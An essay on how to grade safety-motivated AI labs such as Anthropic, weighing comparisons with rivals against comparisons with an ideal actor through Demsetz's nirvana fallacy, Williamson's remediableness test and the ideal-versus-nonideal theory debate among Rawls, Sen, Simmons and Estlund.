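# Judging safety-motivated AI labs against an ideal actor or against their rivals

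## Two ways to grade a safety-motivated AI lab

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. People still call them labs because they used to mainly publish research, but they are now large businesses that sell access to their models and spend heavily on computing power to train new ones.

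A safety-motivated lab is a company that builds frontier AI and justifies doing so as a way to make AI safer. Anthropic is the clearest example, and most of the debate about how to judge such labs is about Anthropic. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and on its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* page it calls itself "an AI safety and research company".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recalls wondering early on whether to work in AI at all. Part of his answer was that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. Many actors can build powerful AI, he argues, so it matters a great deal how carefully each of them trains and tests its models, and whether it holds a model back when something looks wrong. The other part of his case is the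 "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises the bar for everyone else by showing that a company can build the technology responsibly. He adds that this works far better for a company at the frontier, so the need for a leading model is part of the justification from the start.

Much of the dispute is about Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The policy first appeared in September 2023 and is now in version 3.4. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed in the first version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3 separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

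### Why the justification invites a stricter test

A safety-motivated lab has to justify its work in a way that an ordinary firm doesn't. A carmaker sells cars because people want them, and if it meets regulators' standards for brakes and airbags, it has done most of what the public asks of it. A safety-motivated lab builds something that, by its own account, carries serious risks, and it justifies doing so on safety grounds. If its conduct doesn't improve safety, that justification fails, even if the lab has broken no law and its customers are happy.

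An exchange in the autumn of 2026 illustrates the difference. Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate, listed nine complaints about Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted the list with Amodei's reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on his AI newsletter. The complaints include an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the RSP's retreat from unilateral commitments, and a leaked draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled some of these better, including the bill. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he called the chips, the computing deals and the research spending ordinary business. He also pointed out that they came before the call to pace frontier development.

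"Ordinary business" would be a complete reply from an ordinary firm, but it is only about half a reply from Anthropic, whose case for existing is that its business isn't ordinary. The race to the top argument completes the reply, because a company that wants to set an example from the frontier has to pay to be there. Whether that is good enough depends on what a company that really put safety first would have bought in Anthropic's position, and Calvin and Amodei evidently disagree about that.

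Another reason for suspicion is that the safety argument permits Anthropic to do what would make it rich anyway. This came up on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, in a thread about Amodei's earlier essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Amodei had written that nobody can stop AI progress but that people can steer it. One commenter called this propaganda, meaning a message people spread because it is useful to them, whether or not it is true, and asked Anthropic to set out the considerations for and against building a frontier lab. Another replied that there are serious arguments for the belief and that Amodei may well hold it sincerely. Both have a point, because an interest in a conclusion is a reason to check the argument more carefully but not evidence that the conclusion is false. Amodei's November essay and his long reply to Calvin partly meet the first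 commenter's request.

The stricter test holds companies to their stated aims, so it is harder on a lab with good aims than on one that promises nothing. This could badly mislead an employee or customer choosing between labs, because a company that gets halfway to ambitious safety goals may still be much safer than one that never set any. Comparing labs with their rivals is more useful for that choice. The stricter test is useful for checking whether a lab's own argument for its work holds up.

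### Three baselines

Judging a safety-motivated AI lab means comparing its conduct with a baseline, which can be real or imagined conduct. Suppose a lab has just finished training a model, and its researchers want four more months to test it for dangerous behaviour. Rivals will release similar models within weeks, and the lab needs the income from this one to pay for its computing.

The *unconstrained ideal* is what a perfectly safety-focused actor would do without financial, competitive or political limits. Such an actor would take the four months, or eight if the tests turned up something odd, and might never have trained the model at all.

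The *constrained ideal* is the best that an actor who cares only about safety could do within the limits the lab faces, such as bills and competitors. It might spend a month on the most important tests, release the model to a small group of customers under close watch, and publish a list of what it had no time to check.

The *rival baseline* is what competing AI developers do at the time. If they test for two weeks and then release to everyone, a lab that tests for three weeks is ahead of them. The grade depends on which rivals are chosen, since a lab can do better than the average rival but worse than the best one.

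Comparing the world with the lab to the world without it answers a different question, whether the lab should exist.

Rivals are an appealing baseline partly because they are real. Anyone can look up at least some of what they published and when they released their models, while both ideals exist only as descriptions. People who agree on every fact of a lab's record can still disagree about what the ideal actor would have done, and more reporting on the lab won't settle that disagreement.

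### Shortfall and margin

Some notation helps to keep the comparisons apart. Let c stand for the constraints on the lab: its money, the laws that bind it, the behaviour of its rivals and so on. F(c) is the set of options open to the lab under those constraints. V assigns each option a value, here a score for safety. The constrained ideal is then whichever option in F(c) has the highest V, and two quantities describe how the lab has done:

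shortfall = V(best in F(c)) − V(actual)

margin = V(actual) − V(rival)

Take an invented example on a scale from 0 to 100, in which the lab scores 45.

| Baseline | Score | The lab, at 45, is |
|---|---|---|
| Rival baseline | 30 | 15 ahead |
| Constrained ideal | 70 | 25 short |
| Unconstrained ideal | 100 | 55 short |

The lab scores 45, with a margin of 15 and a shortfall of 25. It is correct to say both that the lab leads its field and that it achieves less than half of what safety calls for.

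Of the 55 points separating the lab from the unconstrained ideal, 30 (100 − 70) come from the constraints, and the lab could not have recovered them with any option open to it. The other 25 come from the lab's choices. A critic who blames the lab for all 55 therefore overstates its failings by 30 points. Replying that nobody could score 100 is no defense of the lab's choices, because it doesn't address the other 25.

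The shortfall depends on c, which is open to argument. Adding a constraint can only remove options, so the best available score stays the same or falls. Suppose the lab's defenders add a requirement that the lab always have the most capable model on the market, and the best score under the longer list is 50. The shortfall drops from 25 to 5, even though the lab does nothing differently. Much of the disagreement over how far a lab falls short is about which limits to treat as fixed.

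The margin can also change when the lab's own score doesn't. If rivals improve from 30 to 50, the lab goes from 15 ahead to 5 behind, and if they slip to 10, it is 35 ahead. If the race to the top works, rivals copy the lab's good practices, their scores rise and the margin shrinks. On Amodei's own theory, a wide lead that lasts for years would suggest that rivals aren't copying the lab, unless the lab keeps improving as fast as they copy it.

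### Both verdicts at once

Nobody can measure V directly, so actual judgements tend to be rough. A rough but clear example comes from the LessWrong thread on *The Urgency of Interpretability*, where a commenter offered, as "just my personal opinion", that most frontier AI companies care maybe 10% as much about safety as they should, and that Anthropic cares 15% as much as it should. If the proper amount of care is 100, then by this estimate Anthropic's margin over those companies is 5, which means it cares 50% more than they do, and its shortfall from the ideal is 85.

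This is one person's impression, with no method behind it, so it is worth very little as a measurement. It is useful because it puts the two comparisons in a single sentence, which makes it obvious that they don't conflict. But like many such judgements, it is ambiguous, because "should" could refer to either ideal. The commenter may mean that a company in Anthropic's position could care, and act, more than six times as much as it does, which would be a serious accusation. If the 100 instead describes a world without competitors or investors, some of the 85-point shortfall is outside the company's control.

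Care also differs from results. The *Urgency of Interpretability* thread also includes a guess about effects: if the average lab's influence on the future is −100 for each dollar it spends, Anthropic's is −75. That is better than average, but zero would mean no influence, so the guess still implies that Anthropic does harm overall. The commenter added that there is a significant chance, though below one half, that Anthropic's actual consequences are the worst of any company's, because a larger but still inadequate focus on safety could create false confidence and keep good regulation from passing. If that is possible, a lab could put more effort into safety than its rivals and still have worse outcomes, so anyone who uses V has to say whether it measures effort or outcomes.

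Mowshowitz reaches the same two conclusions without using numbers. He thinks a company can be the best of the available alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". In his view, people's opinions of Anthropic depend on which parts of its record they care about and on what they believe would be sufficient. He thinks the company looks very good if the problems of AI safety are hard but Anthropic's methods could solve them, but that the outlook is grim for everyone, however the labs rank, if the problems are much harder than that.

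Amodei's defence against Calvin uses another yardstick, cost. He argues that the things Anthropic did for safety in the past year at its own commercial expense far outweigh Calvin's list, citing its support for SB 53, a Californian AI law, and its strong safeguards against biological misuse. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial but suspects that other legitimate considerations forced the company's decision in several cases. Sacrifices like these are decent evidence about motive, since they show what the company gave up compared with its most profitable course. They are weaker evidence about V, because a lab can give up a lot of profit for a safety measure and still be 25 points short of the best it could have done.

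### The two charges

Praising a lab for beating its rivals invites the objection that this is grading on a curve, or scoring the lab by its rank instead of by a fixed standard. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blog post that checks labs' reputations against their publications, gives the ranking that people in AI safety generally believe: Anthropic first, then DeepMind, then OpenAI and Thinking Machines tied, then Mistral, Meta and xAI, and finally Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. That ranking would be the same whether the top lab devoted 90% of its research to safety or 9%. The post's author thinks the share should be very high, but sets that argument aside and tries to measure only the actual share.

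A critic who compares the lab with an ideal faces the opposite charge, that no company in the lab's position could behave as the critic wants. In the worked example, the charge is fair against someone who objects that 45 isn't 100, but not against someone who objects that it isn't 70, because the lab could have reached 70. The charge is much older than AI labs. Its best-known version comes from the economist Harold Demsetz, who accused colleagues of judging real institutions against ideal ones that nobody could set up.

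## The nirvana fallacy and when the charge holds

Demsetz made the accusation in a 1969 paper, "Information and Efficiency: Another Viewpoint". He was replying to his fellow economist Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that free markets put too little money into invention. Arrow's complaint about markets has the same form as many complaints about AI labs: the present arrangement falls short of the best imaginable one, so something else should replace it.

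### Arrow's case and Demsetz's reply

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) treats invention as the production of information and argues that competing firms will produce too little of it.

Part of the trouble is that nobody can predict what a research project will yield. Inventors can't easily insure themselves against failure, because they have less reason to succeed when someone else bears the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. Inventors also struggle to keep the value of what they find, because a buyer can copy information for next to nothing, and using it in a product reveals at least part of it to rivals.

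The last difficulty is that a market can't both reward the inventor and spread the invention as widely as possible. Once information exists, passing it on costs almost nothing, so the ideal price is zero, but at that price the inventor earns nothing. At any higher price, some people who could have used the invention go without it.

Arrow concluded that a free enterprise economy would underinvest in invention and research "(as compared with an ideal)". He added that the best allocation would require the government, or some other body not governed by profit and loss, to finance them.

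In *Alligators in Nirvana*, a 2019 speech, Hester Peirce, a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, says Demsetz was willing to concede that markets fall short of the ideal. He objected that Arrow had examined the market closely, found it wanting, and then recommended an alternative he had hardly examined. Demsetz called this the "nirvana approach", and economists now call it the nirvana fallacy. It presents a choice "between an ideal norm and an existing 'imperfect' institutional arrangement", when the real choice is between several imperfect arrangements. Peirce borrows an illustration from the economist George Stigler, in which the judge of an opera competition hears the first singer make some mistakes and gives the prize to the second without hearing her sing.

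This is a little hard on Arrow. He had a real alternative in mind, since universities, governments and private individuals already did most basic research. He also admitted in his last pages that governments would struggle to decide how much to spend, and that contracts which pay a researcher's costs plus a fixed fee lead to abuses. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach*, a chapter on Demsetz's work, points out that Demsetz knew this. He complained that none of it made Arrow reconsider his verdict on the market. He was right about that, because Arrow listed the defects of both systems but never weighed them against each other.

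### Three errors

Demsetz thought that the nirvana approach leads people into three more specific errors, and each has a counterpart in complaints about AI labs.

The *grass is always greener* fallacy is to assume that an alternative works better without examining it. Demsetz's example was Arrow, who argued for government finance because the market was imperfect. Demsetz partly examined the government alternative himself. He argued that government employees dislike risk as much as anyone, and that politicians held back promising improvements to the postal service because layoffs might lose them votes.

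The matching complaint about labs is that a company that has to sell its models can't put safety first, so a public project should build frontier AI instead. The claim about companies may well be true. But a public project would have its own pressures, such as ministers who want results before an election, and a critic who hasn't looked into them doesn't know whether the project would be safer.

The *free lunch* fallacy is to treat something costly as if it were free. Arrow had imagined a market in "commodity-options", contracts under which a seller delivers goods only if a particular event occurs, such as a drought. If people could buy these contracts for every possible event, they could trade away any risk they didn't want. Real economies have few such markets, and Arrow called the result nonoptimal. Demsetz replied that markets cost money to run, and if one costs more than it is worth,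 nothing is wrong with its absence. Similarly, he argued, mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because it is too expensive to dig up, and nobody calls that inefficient.

A critic makes the same mistake by condemning a lab merely because it released a model before testing it for every dangerous behaviour. Researchers can always think of another test, just as there is always more ore. The lab in the earlier example that wants four more months would lose the income that pays for its computing. The delay may still be well worth it, but the critic has to count the lost income. *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015), a blog post on the paper, adds that even a move to a better arrangement uses up resources.

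The *people could be different* fallacy is to judge a system as if the people in it had different motives. Arrow had pointed out that insurers leave some risks uncovered because insured people take less care. Demsetz answered that carelessness is one of the costs of insurance, much as shirking is one of the costs of employing people. It makes no sense to call an insurance market inefficient because it would work better with more careful customers.

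The equivalent complaint about AI labs is that staff should ignore the value of their shares when they decide whether to release a model. Perhaps they should, but people with a large stake in a decision tend to find reasons for the profitable option. A critic would do better to propose that people without shares make the decision, which could work even if nobody's character improves.

Defenders of a lab can easily abuse this third point. Demsetz was writing about the motives of whole populations, which no policymaker can change at will. A lab's leaders are in a different position because their own choices are being judged. If they could have delayed a release but preferred the money, that preference is what the critic objects to, so it can't excuse them. Leaders can fairly treat the motives of rivals, investors and customers as limits on what they can do, but not their own motives.

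### Measuring a gap and choosing an option

People use ideals to measure how far something falls short and to choose what to do about it. The LessWrong commenter who guessed that Anthropic cares 15% as much as it should was measuring. The guess may be badly wrong, but its accuracy doesn't depend on whether a better lab exists. Someone who says that customers should leave Anthropic, or that its engineers should resign, is recommending a choice, and whether that is good advice depends on where the customers and engineers would go.

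Demsetz had no objection to measuring. In a passage that *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* quotes, he allows economists to use an ideal as a yardstick, as long as they measure all the practical alternatives against it and pick the one that seems likely to come closest. A line of algebra shows how little the ideal then contributes to the choice. Let I be the ideal's score for safety, and let V(a) and V(b) be the scores of two options open to a lab. Then

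I − V(a) < I − V(b) exactly when V(a) > V(b)

The ideal's score does not affect how two options rank. Option a is closer to the ideal than option b whenever a scores higher, whether the ideal scores 100 or 1,000. The lab that scores 45 should change course if its best alternative scores 70, but carry on if its best alternative scores 40, however far it remains from the ideal.

A critic therefore commits the fallacy by concluding that a lab should act differently because it falls short of a standard, when nobody has named an attainable alternative. Saying only that "this lab is nowhere near safe enough" is not an example of the fallacy, however high the standard. If the critic adds "so it should act differently", the argument is incomplete until they say what the lab should do. "Stop" is a good answer, since a lab can stop, but the critic then has to consider what would follow.

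Comparing a lab with an ideal actor can be useful to others even when it doesn't determine what the lab should do. A government might conclude from the comparison, for instance, that even the best lab available is too dangerous. Political philosophers, notably John Rawls, Amartya Sen and David Estlund, have long disagreed about how much ideal standards are worth in general.

### A test in four steps

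The economist Oliver Williamson turned Demsetz's point into a rule, which he called remediableness. As Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, puts it, analysts should presume that an existing arrangement is efficient unless someone can describe a feasible alternative and put it in place at an expected net gain. The costs of putting it in place count against the gain. Applied to AI labs, this suggests a test for anyone who says that a lab should have acted differently:

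1. Name the alternative.
2. Say who could carry it out.
3. State its cost, including the cost of the change itself.
4. Compare it, with that cost included, with what the lab actually did.

The second step matters more for labs than it did for Williamson's markets, because criticism of a lab usually assigns blame. A lab isn't to blame for the absence of an alternative that only a government could carry out, though it may be to blame for lobbying against it.

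Demsetz gave an economic example of each result. He accepted the proposal to abolish legal monopolies, because governments can abolish them and the resulting competition works in fairly predictable ways. He did not accept the proposal to deal with moral hazard outside the market, because its supporters could not claim to have got rid of moral hazard and could not yet predict how the government bodies in charge would behave.

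One complaint about Anthropic that passes the test is the LessWrong commenter's request for the considerations for and against building a frontier lab. This is a definite alternative that Anthropic's leaders could carry out without anyone's permission. It would take some of their time and give opponents a few awkward admissions to quote. But outsiders could then check an argument on which the company's whole justification depends, which they can't do with a bare claim that nobody can stop AI progress. That benefit outweighs the drawbacks, and Amodei has since partly met the request, which is good evidence that the company could bear these drawbacks. The gain in safety is probably small, however, which would make the complaint a minor one even though it passes the test.

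The complaint that a public project should be building frontier AI fails, at least as a criticism of Anthropic, because only governments could set up such a project. It also describes the project only vaguely and leaves out what it would take to recruit researchers, buy computing power, and either close the existing companies or race against them. Without those details, there is nothing to compare with Anthropic's conduct. A critic who supplied them might have an excellent proposal for a government, and could then criticize Anthropic if it fought the proposal.

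Many serious disputes pass the first two steps easily. Calvin's complaint about Anthropic's computing deals implies an obvious alternative, buying less, which Anthropic could have done. The race to the top argument is a reply about what would be lost by buying less. Whether or not it is right, nobody could fairly accuse Calvin of the nirvana fallacy.

### Demsetz's own lapse

The law professor Daniel Cole (2013), in *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, accuses Demsetz of committing the nirvana fallacy, the error Demsetz himself made famous. Two years before his attack on Arrow, Demsetz published "Toward a Theory of Property Rights", which compares land that a community holds in common with land that individuals own. He argued that a community would find it very costly to agree on rules for its common land, partly because he assumed that every member would have to consent,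 and he concluded that private ownership was better. But according to Cole, Demsetz made no effort to estimate what it would cost to convert common land into private property.

If Cole is right, Demsetz broke his own rule. That is embarrassing for Demsetz but does little to weaken the rule, since Cole's criticism relies on it. Cole also accepts that private ownership may have the advantages Demsetz claimed, and argues only that Demsetz's analysis was not enough to show it.

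The case shows that the error can favour any side, including markets and companies. Someone who defends a lab by saying that a more reckless company would replace it if it closed is also comparing a real lab with an imagined alternative, in this case a worse one. The defender should have to say which company would take over the lab's customers and staff, and how much more recklessly it would behave.

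### Protecting whatever exists

A more serious worry is that almost any proposal looks unrealistic to people who would rather not adopt it. If critics may compare a lab only with feasible alternatives, and the lab's supporters decide what is feasible, the lab will always look good.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi takes this logic to its conclusion in *The Pointlessness of Pareto* (1991). A situation is Pareto optimal when no change could make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Calabresi points out that nobody would have a reason to object to a change that harms no one, so if people knew of such a change and could make it, they would already have done so. Once the costs of bargaining and of finding things out count as real limits, whatever exists is already Pareto optimal. He adds that this doesn't make it desirable.

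A lab's shortfall also disappears if every obstacle counts as a constraint. If the reluctance of the lab's own board counts, for example, the only option left is whatever the board chose, so the shortfall is zero. This defence is worthless because it works equally well for every lab, including the most reckless company in the industry.

The charge of utopianism has been used in favor of large technology companies before. Hazlett's *The Nirvana Fallacy in "Hipster Antitrust"* uses Demsetz's ideas against legal scholars such as Lina Khan and Tim Wu, who want tougher action against companies like Amazon. Yet Wu had called for breaking up Facebook, Google and Amazon, which courts and regulators could at least attempt, so the useful question is whether it would do more good than harm. Hazlett's case is stronger when he cites evidence, such as Demsetz's finding that in industries dominated by a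 few firms, the larger firms tended to earn higher profits than their smaller rivals. If collusion were the explanation, firms of every size should have done well. This argument is about how real markets work and doesn't depend on the charge of utopianism.

The best reply to the worry is that the test's fourth step compares options by their effect on safety, so a change that makes a lab safer can count as better even if it makes investors poorer. The investors' losses matter only if they would damage safety later, for example by leaving the lab unable to pay its researchers. Calabresi's result depends on a different standard, under which a single loser is enough to rule out an improvement.

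Williamson also treats efficiency as a presumption that critics can overturn. One way is to show that the obstacles to a better arrangement are unfair. He thinks the money an established firm has sunk into its current methods may justify a delay in replacing them, but predatory behaviour towards competitors does not. By the same reasoning, a lab shouldn't be excused by a limit it lobbied to create.

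Critics should not bear the whole burden of proof. Anyone who calls an alternative unrealistic is making a factual claim, and should say what stands in the way and what it would take to remove it. This is especially true of a lab, which knows its own finances and schedules far better than any outsider does. If a lab says it couldn't spend another month on testing, it should be able to say what it would have lost by doing so.

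## What ideal and nonideal theory say about standards for labs

Political philosophers have a similar problem. Some describe a perfectly just society, and others ask what use that description is to people living in an unjust one. Their conclusions are about societies, so they don't automatically apply to companies. But much of the argument is about how standards work in general, and that part applies fairly well to AI labs.

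### Rawls's assumptions

John Rawls introduced the distinction between ideal and nonideal theory in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to Valentini's survey of the debate, *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* (2012), Rawls's ideal theory assumes that everyone does what justice requires of them and that conditions are favourable, meaning that the society is developed enough to achieve justice. Nonideal theory drops at least one of these assumptions. When some people do what they should and others don't, philosophers call the situation *partial compliance*.

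Rawls mostly wrote ideal theory and gave only a few pages to partial compliance. He admitted that injustice was the more pressing problem, but he thought nobody could understand it systematically without starting from an account of justice.

His ideal is more modest than the unconstrained ideal for labs. He assumes that nobody does wrong, but that resources are still moderately scarce and people still care more about their own aims than about other people's. The equivalent for AI would be an industry in which every developer, investor and government does its part, but computing power still costs money.

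Suppose the lab in the worked example, which scores 45, could reach 90 in such an industry. The constrained ideal is still 70 and the unconstrained ideal is still 100. Of the 30 points between those two ideals, the lab can't reach 20 because other people aren't doing their part, and it couldn't reach the other 10 in even the best-behaved industry. Somebody is at fault for the 20, which defenders tend to forget when they describe competition as if it were a natural force.

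### Three disputes under one name

Valentini argues that people use "ideal" and "nonideal" in three separate disputes, and often talk past each other as a result. Each dispute has a counterpart in arguments about AI labs.

| Dispute | Question | Charge about AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Full or partial compliance | What should people do when others don't do their part? | The lab hides behind its rivals' recklessness |
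| Utopian or realistic | Which facts should limit a standard? | Critics demand what no company could do |
| End state or transition | Does improvement require a picture of the perfect outcome? | Graders put labs in order without saying what a good lab would be |

Valentini takes from the philosopher David Miller three possible answers to what people should do under partial compliance, when others don't do their part: their fair share, more than it, or less. A fair share is the contribution that would solve the problem if everyone made theirs. Liam Murphy has argued that nobody owes more than their fair share, but Valentini's examples suggest that the right answer varies.

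Sandra is very rich and lives among people in severe poverty. Her fair share would help only a handful of them, and she could help many more at little cost to herself, so she should probably give more. Hugh campaigns for reform for five hours a week. The campaign needs new campaigners far more than extra hours from Hugh, so his fair share may be enough. Jason could protest against the unjust jailing of an activist, but the protest will work only if many people join, and nobody else will. It isn't obvious that he has to protest at all.

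A lab can be in all of these positions at once. It is like Sandra when it publishes safety research that anyone can use, since each result helps even if rivals publish nothing. It is like Hugh when it lobbies for a safety law and legislators mainly want to hear from more companies. It is like Jason when it considers turning away a dangerous customer whom three rivals are eager to serve, though it may have other reasons to refuse. "Our rivals don't do this" is therefore a decent defence for skipping a measure if it works only when everyone takes part, but a poor one if the measure would do some good whoever else joined in.

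Valentini tentatively suggests that people should do whatever is reasonably within their power. She admits that philosophers still have to work out what "reasonably" means, so a grader can sensibly ask whether a lab has met this standard but will get little help from it in answering.

Valentini illustrates the dispute between utopian and realistic standards with the example of giving to the poor. Suppose justice requires the wealthy to give away 60% of their income. Most will ignore a demand that large, so a realist who wants results might ask for 1%. The wealthy may well give that much, but anyone who then treats 1% as the standard will lose sight of how far short of justice they fall. Valentini is sympathetic to political theorist Joseph Carens's proposal that the choice of standard should depend on its purpose. Under his proposal, we should disregard people's bad behaviour when measuring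 how far they fall short, but take it into account when making recommendations that have to work.

Applied to labs, ideal theory gives a standard for measuring how far a lab falls short, while nonideal theory helps in choosing among the options available. The same score can't serve both purposes. If the best a lab can reach is 70 out of 100, it is a mistake to tell it to score 100, and also a mistake to treat 70 as safe.

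### Simmons and the highest peak

The sharpest disagreement was about end states. In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), A. John Simmons complains that philosophers had given Rawls's distinction little serious attention, and that much of what they had said about it was superficial or misguided. He sides with Rawls. As Valentini sets out his argument, a step towards justice has to be morally permissible, likely to succeed, and on a feasible path to the goal. Simmons thinks nobody can apply these tests without an ideal, because the ideal determines what is permissible and what counts as success.

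He explains the point with mountains. A climber who wants to reach the highest peak shouldn't simply head for the taller of two nearby peaks, because it may not lead there. Which of the smaller peaks is higher, he writes, "matters conclusively only if they are both on equally feasible paths" to the highest one.

Suppose the lab at 45 has two ways to improve its testing. It could build a private testing team, which would raise its score to 55 next year, but since no outsider could check the team's work, the score would level off at 60. Or it could train independent inspectors, who would learn slowly, so the score would be only 50 next year but would reach 80 within five years. A grader who looks only one year ahead will choose the private team, and Simmons is right that this could be a serious mistake.

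However, the grader can avoid the mistake by comparing 60 with 80. That requires a forecast of where each path leads, which is hard, but not knowledge of the highest peak. The test of permissibility doesn't obviously require a full ideal either. Most people can tell that a lab shouldn't steal a rival's research, even to make its own models safer, without first describing a perfect AI industry. Simmons makes a strong case for looking further ahead, but his argument for starting with perfection is weaker.

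The case for looking ahead is awkward for anyone who judges Anthropic only by its present conduct, whether they admire the company or not. Amodei's race to the top accepts some added risk now in exchange for more careful rivals later. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), a blog post, points out that nonideal theory has to deal with such trade-offs, including whether to sacrifice one generation for the sake of those that follow. A defender of Anthropic who relies on the race to the top should therefore explain where it is meant to take the industry. The explanation need not describe perfection, but it should be definite enough for outsiders to tell, in a few years, whether the industry is getting there.

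### Sen and the ranking of two labs

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thinks the search for a perfectly just society is mostly irrelevant. In "What Do We Want from a Theory of Justice?" (2006, reprinted in Goodin and Pettit's *Contemporary Political Philosophy*), he calls that search the "transcendental" approach and contrasts it with a "comparative" approach, which ranks the available options. He argues that we don't need a description of perfect justice to rank them, and that having one wouldn't be enough.

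Comparing two things doesn't require knowing the ideal, because the comparison is usually about only those two things. Everest is the tallest mountain, but knowing this doesn't help anyone compare Kanchenjunga with Mont Blanc. In the same way, people could see that abolishing slavery would make a society more just without knowing what a perfectly just society would be like.

Knowing which option is best isn't enough to rank the others. Someone who thinks the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world may still prefer Van Gogh to Gauguin, or the other way round. A society can also fall short of perfection in many ways at once, and a description of perfection doesn't settle how much each failure counts.

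Simmons has a reply to the mountain comparison, since he accepts that nobody needs Everest to compare two smaller peaks and objects only that the comparison may not settle which way to go. So Sen's argument is safest when the question really is which of two things is better, as it is for someone choosing between labs. Take three invented labs, with marks out of ten:

| | Testing | Security | Openness |
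|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Lab B | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Lab C | 4 | 3 | 5 |

A and B both score higher than C on every measure, so a grader can rank C last without imagining a perfect lab. Choosing between A and B is harder, and comparing them with a perfect lab that scores three tens doesn't help. A falls short of it by 2, 6 and 4 points and B by 5, 3 and 4, which is 12 in total for each. If testing counts double, the gaps become 14 for A and 17 for B, so A wins, and if security counts double, they become 18 and 15, so B wins. The ranking depends on the weights, and a grader who has them can add up the marks directly. With testing counted double, A has 26 points and B has 23, the same three-point lead.

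Graders may never agree on the weights. Sen expects this kind of disagreement, and gives the example of three children who quarrel over a flute. Only the first can play it, the second has no other toys, and the third made it. Each has a serious claim, and Sen doubts that reasoning will always produce a single winner. But he thinks an incomplete ranking is still useful, because people who disagree about the flute can agree that famine in a rich world is unjust. Similarly, graders who disagree about A and B can agree about C, which may be the lab that most needs their attention.

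Comparing labs on openness is a little harder than comparing mountains by height, because a lab can be too open. A lab that publishes very little about its models' dangerous abilities leaves outsiders unable to check them, but one that publishes everything may help attackers. If one lab publishes more than another, a grader needs some idea of the right amount before saying which does better. But the grader only needs a view about this one practice, which is much less than a description of a perfect lab.

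Labs can be ranked without comparing them to a perfect one, but the ranking doesn't show whether the best lab is any good. In *Just and Juster* (2016), the philosopher David Estlund grants that people could choose between options with only an ordering from less just to more just, and asks whether the ordering is all that matters. It may be for a customer who has to use one of the labs, but it clearly isn't for an engineer deciding whether to work in the industry at all, because the best lab could still be a place where nobody careful should work.

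### Estlund on "cannot" and "will not"

In *Precis of Utopophobia*, a summary of his book, Estlund (2020) argues that predicting nobody will ever meet a demanding standard, as its critics often do, doesn't refute it. A theory of justice could be true even if no society had much chance of living up to it. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that nobody has to do what they can't do, but he objects to inferring that people can't do something from the fact that they won't. For example, he says he could easily dance like a chicken during a lecture, even though he isn't going to.

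Estlund's harder case is Bill, who has no phobia or compulsion but dumps his household rubbish because he is too selfish to bring himself to stop. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, Estlund (2011) argues that a person can do something if and only if she would tend to succeed if she tried and didn't give up. By this definition Bill can take his rubbish to the kerb, so he is still required to. Estlund then imagines a queue of people behind Bill, all with the same excuse. If the excuse fails for Bill, it fails for everyone in the queue, even if the queue contains every human being.

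The philosopher David Wiens has challenged the claim that people who can't bring themselves to do something are still able to do it, and Estlund defends it in *Reply to Wiens* (2015). Their disagreement matters less for companies than for people like Bill, because a board that can't bring itself to delay a release can give the decision to someone who can, an option Bill doesn't have.

Suppose a lab says it cannot slow down. By Estlund's definition, it can if its leaders would get a delay by ordering one and not backing down. In nearly every case they would. A chief executive might lose the job first and so be unable to delay the release alone, but the board and the chief executive can do it together.

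The lab probably means that it would lose too much by slowing down. That may be true, but it is a different claim from being unable to slow down. In the notation used earlier, the delay belongs in F(c), the set of options open to the lab, and the disagreement is about its value, V. Outsiders would have something to check if the lab said "we will not, because we would lose a third of our income and most of our best researchers" instead of closing the discussion with "we cannot". Sometimes a lab really is unable to delay, for example when it has run out of money and can't pay for another month of tests, but this is rarer than the word "cannot" suggests.

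People also sometimes have an excuse for failing to do the right thing. Estlund imagines someone who could save lives by crossing a glass bridge high above a canyon but is too frightened to step onto it. The fear may make this person less blameworthy, although crossing is still the right thing to do. But if the same person would cross to rescue a cat, fear of heights does little to explain the failure to cross to save lives. Similarly, if a lab has delayed a product for two months to improve its design, fear of falling behind rivals is a weak excuse for refusing two months of safety testing.

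Amodei's claim that nobody can stop AI progress is reasonable as a statement about Anthropic, since other developers would carry on however hard the company tried to stop it. The claim is much less secure as a statement about all developers together, because evidence that they will not stop doesn't show that they are unable to.

Estlund poses a puzzle about such groups. A patient will die without surgery, but will die in agony if one doctor, Slice, cuts him open and the other, Patch, doesn't stitch him up. Each doctor will go golfing whatever the other does. Slice shouldn't cut, since nobody will stitch, and Patch has nothing to stitch, yet the patient has surely been wronged. Estlund calls the cutting and stitching a *plural requirement*, meaning that both ought to happen and that each doctor becomes obliged to act if the other does.

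A long testing period might do good only if two labs both adopted it. Each could then truthfully say that adopting it alone would achieve nothing. But on Estlund's account, each would have to adopt it as soon as the other did, so a grader can ask whether a lab has promised to do so. The question applies to Anthropic because version 3 of its RSP makes separate recommendations for the industry, and a lab that recommends a precaution to everyone should be ready to adopt it once the others have.

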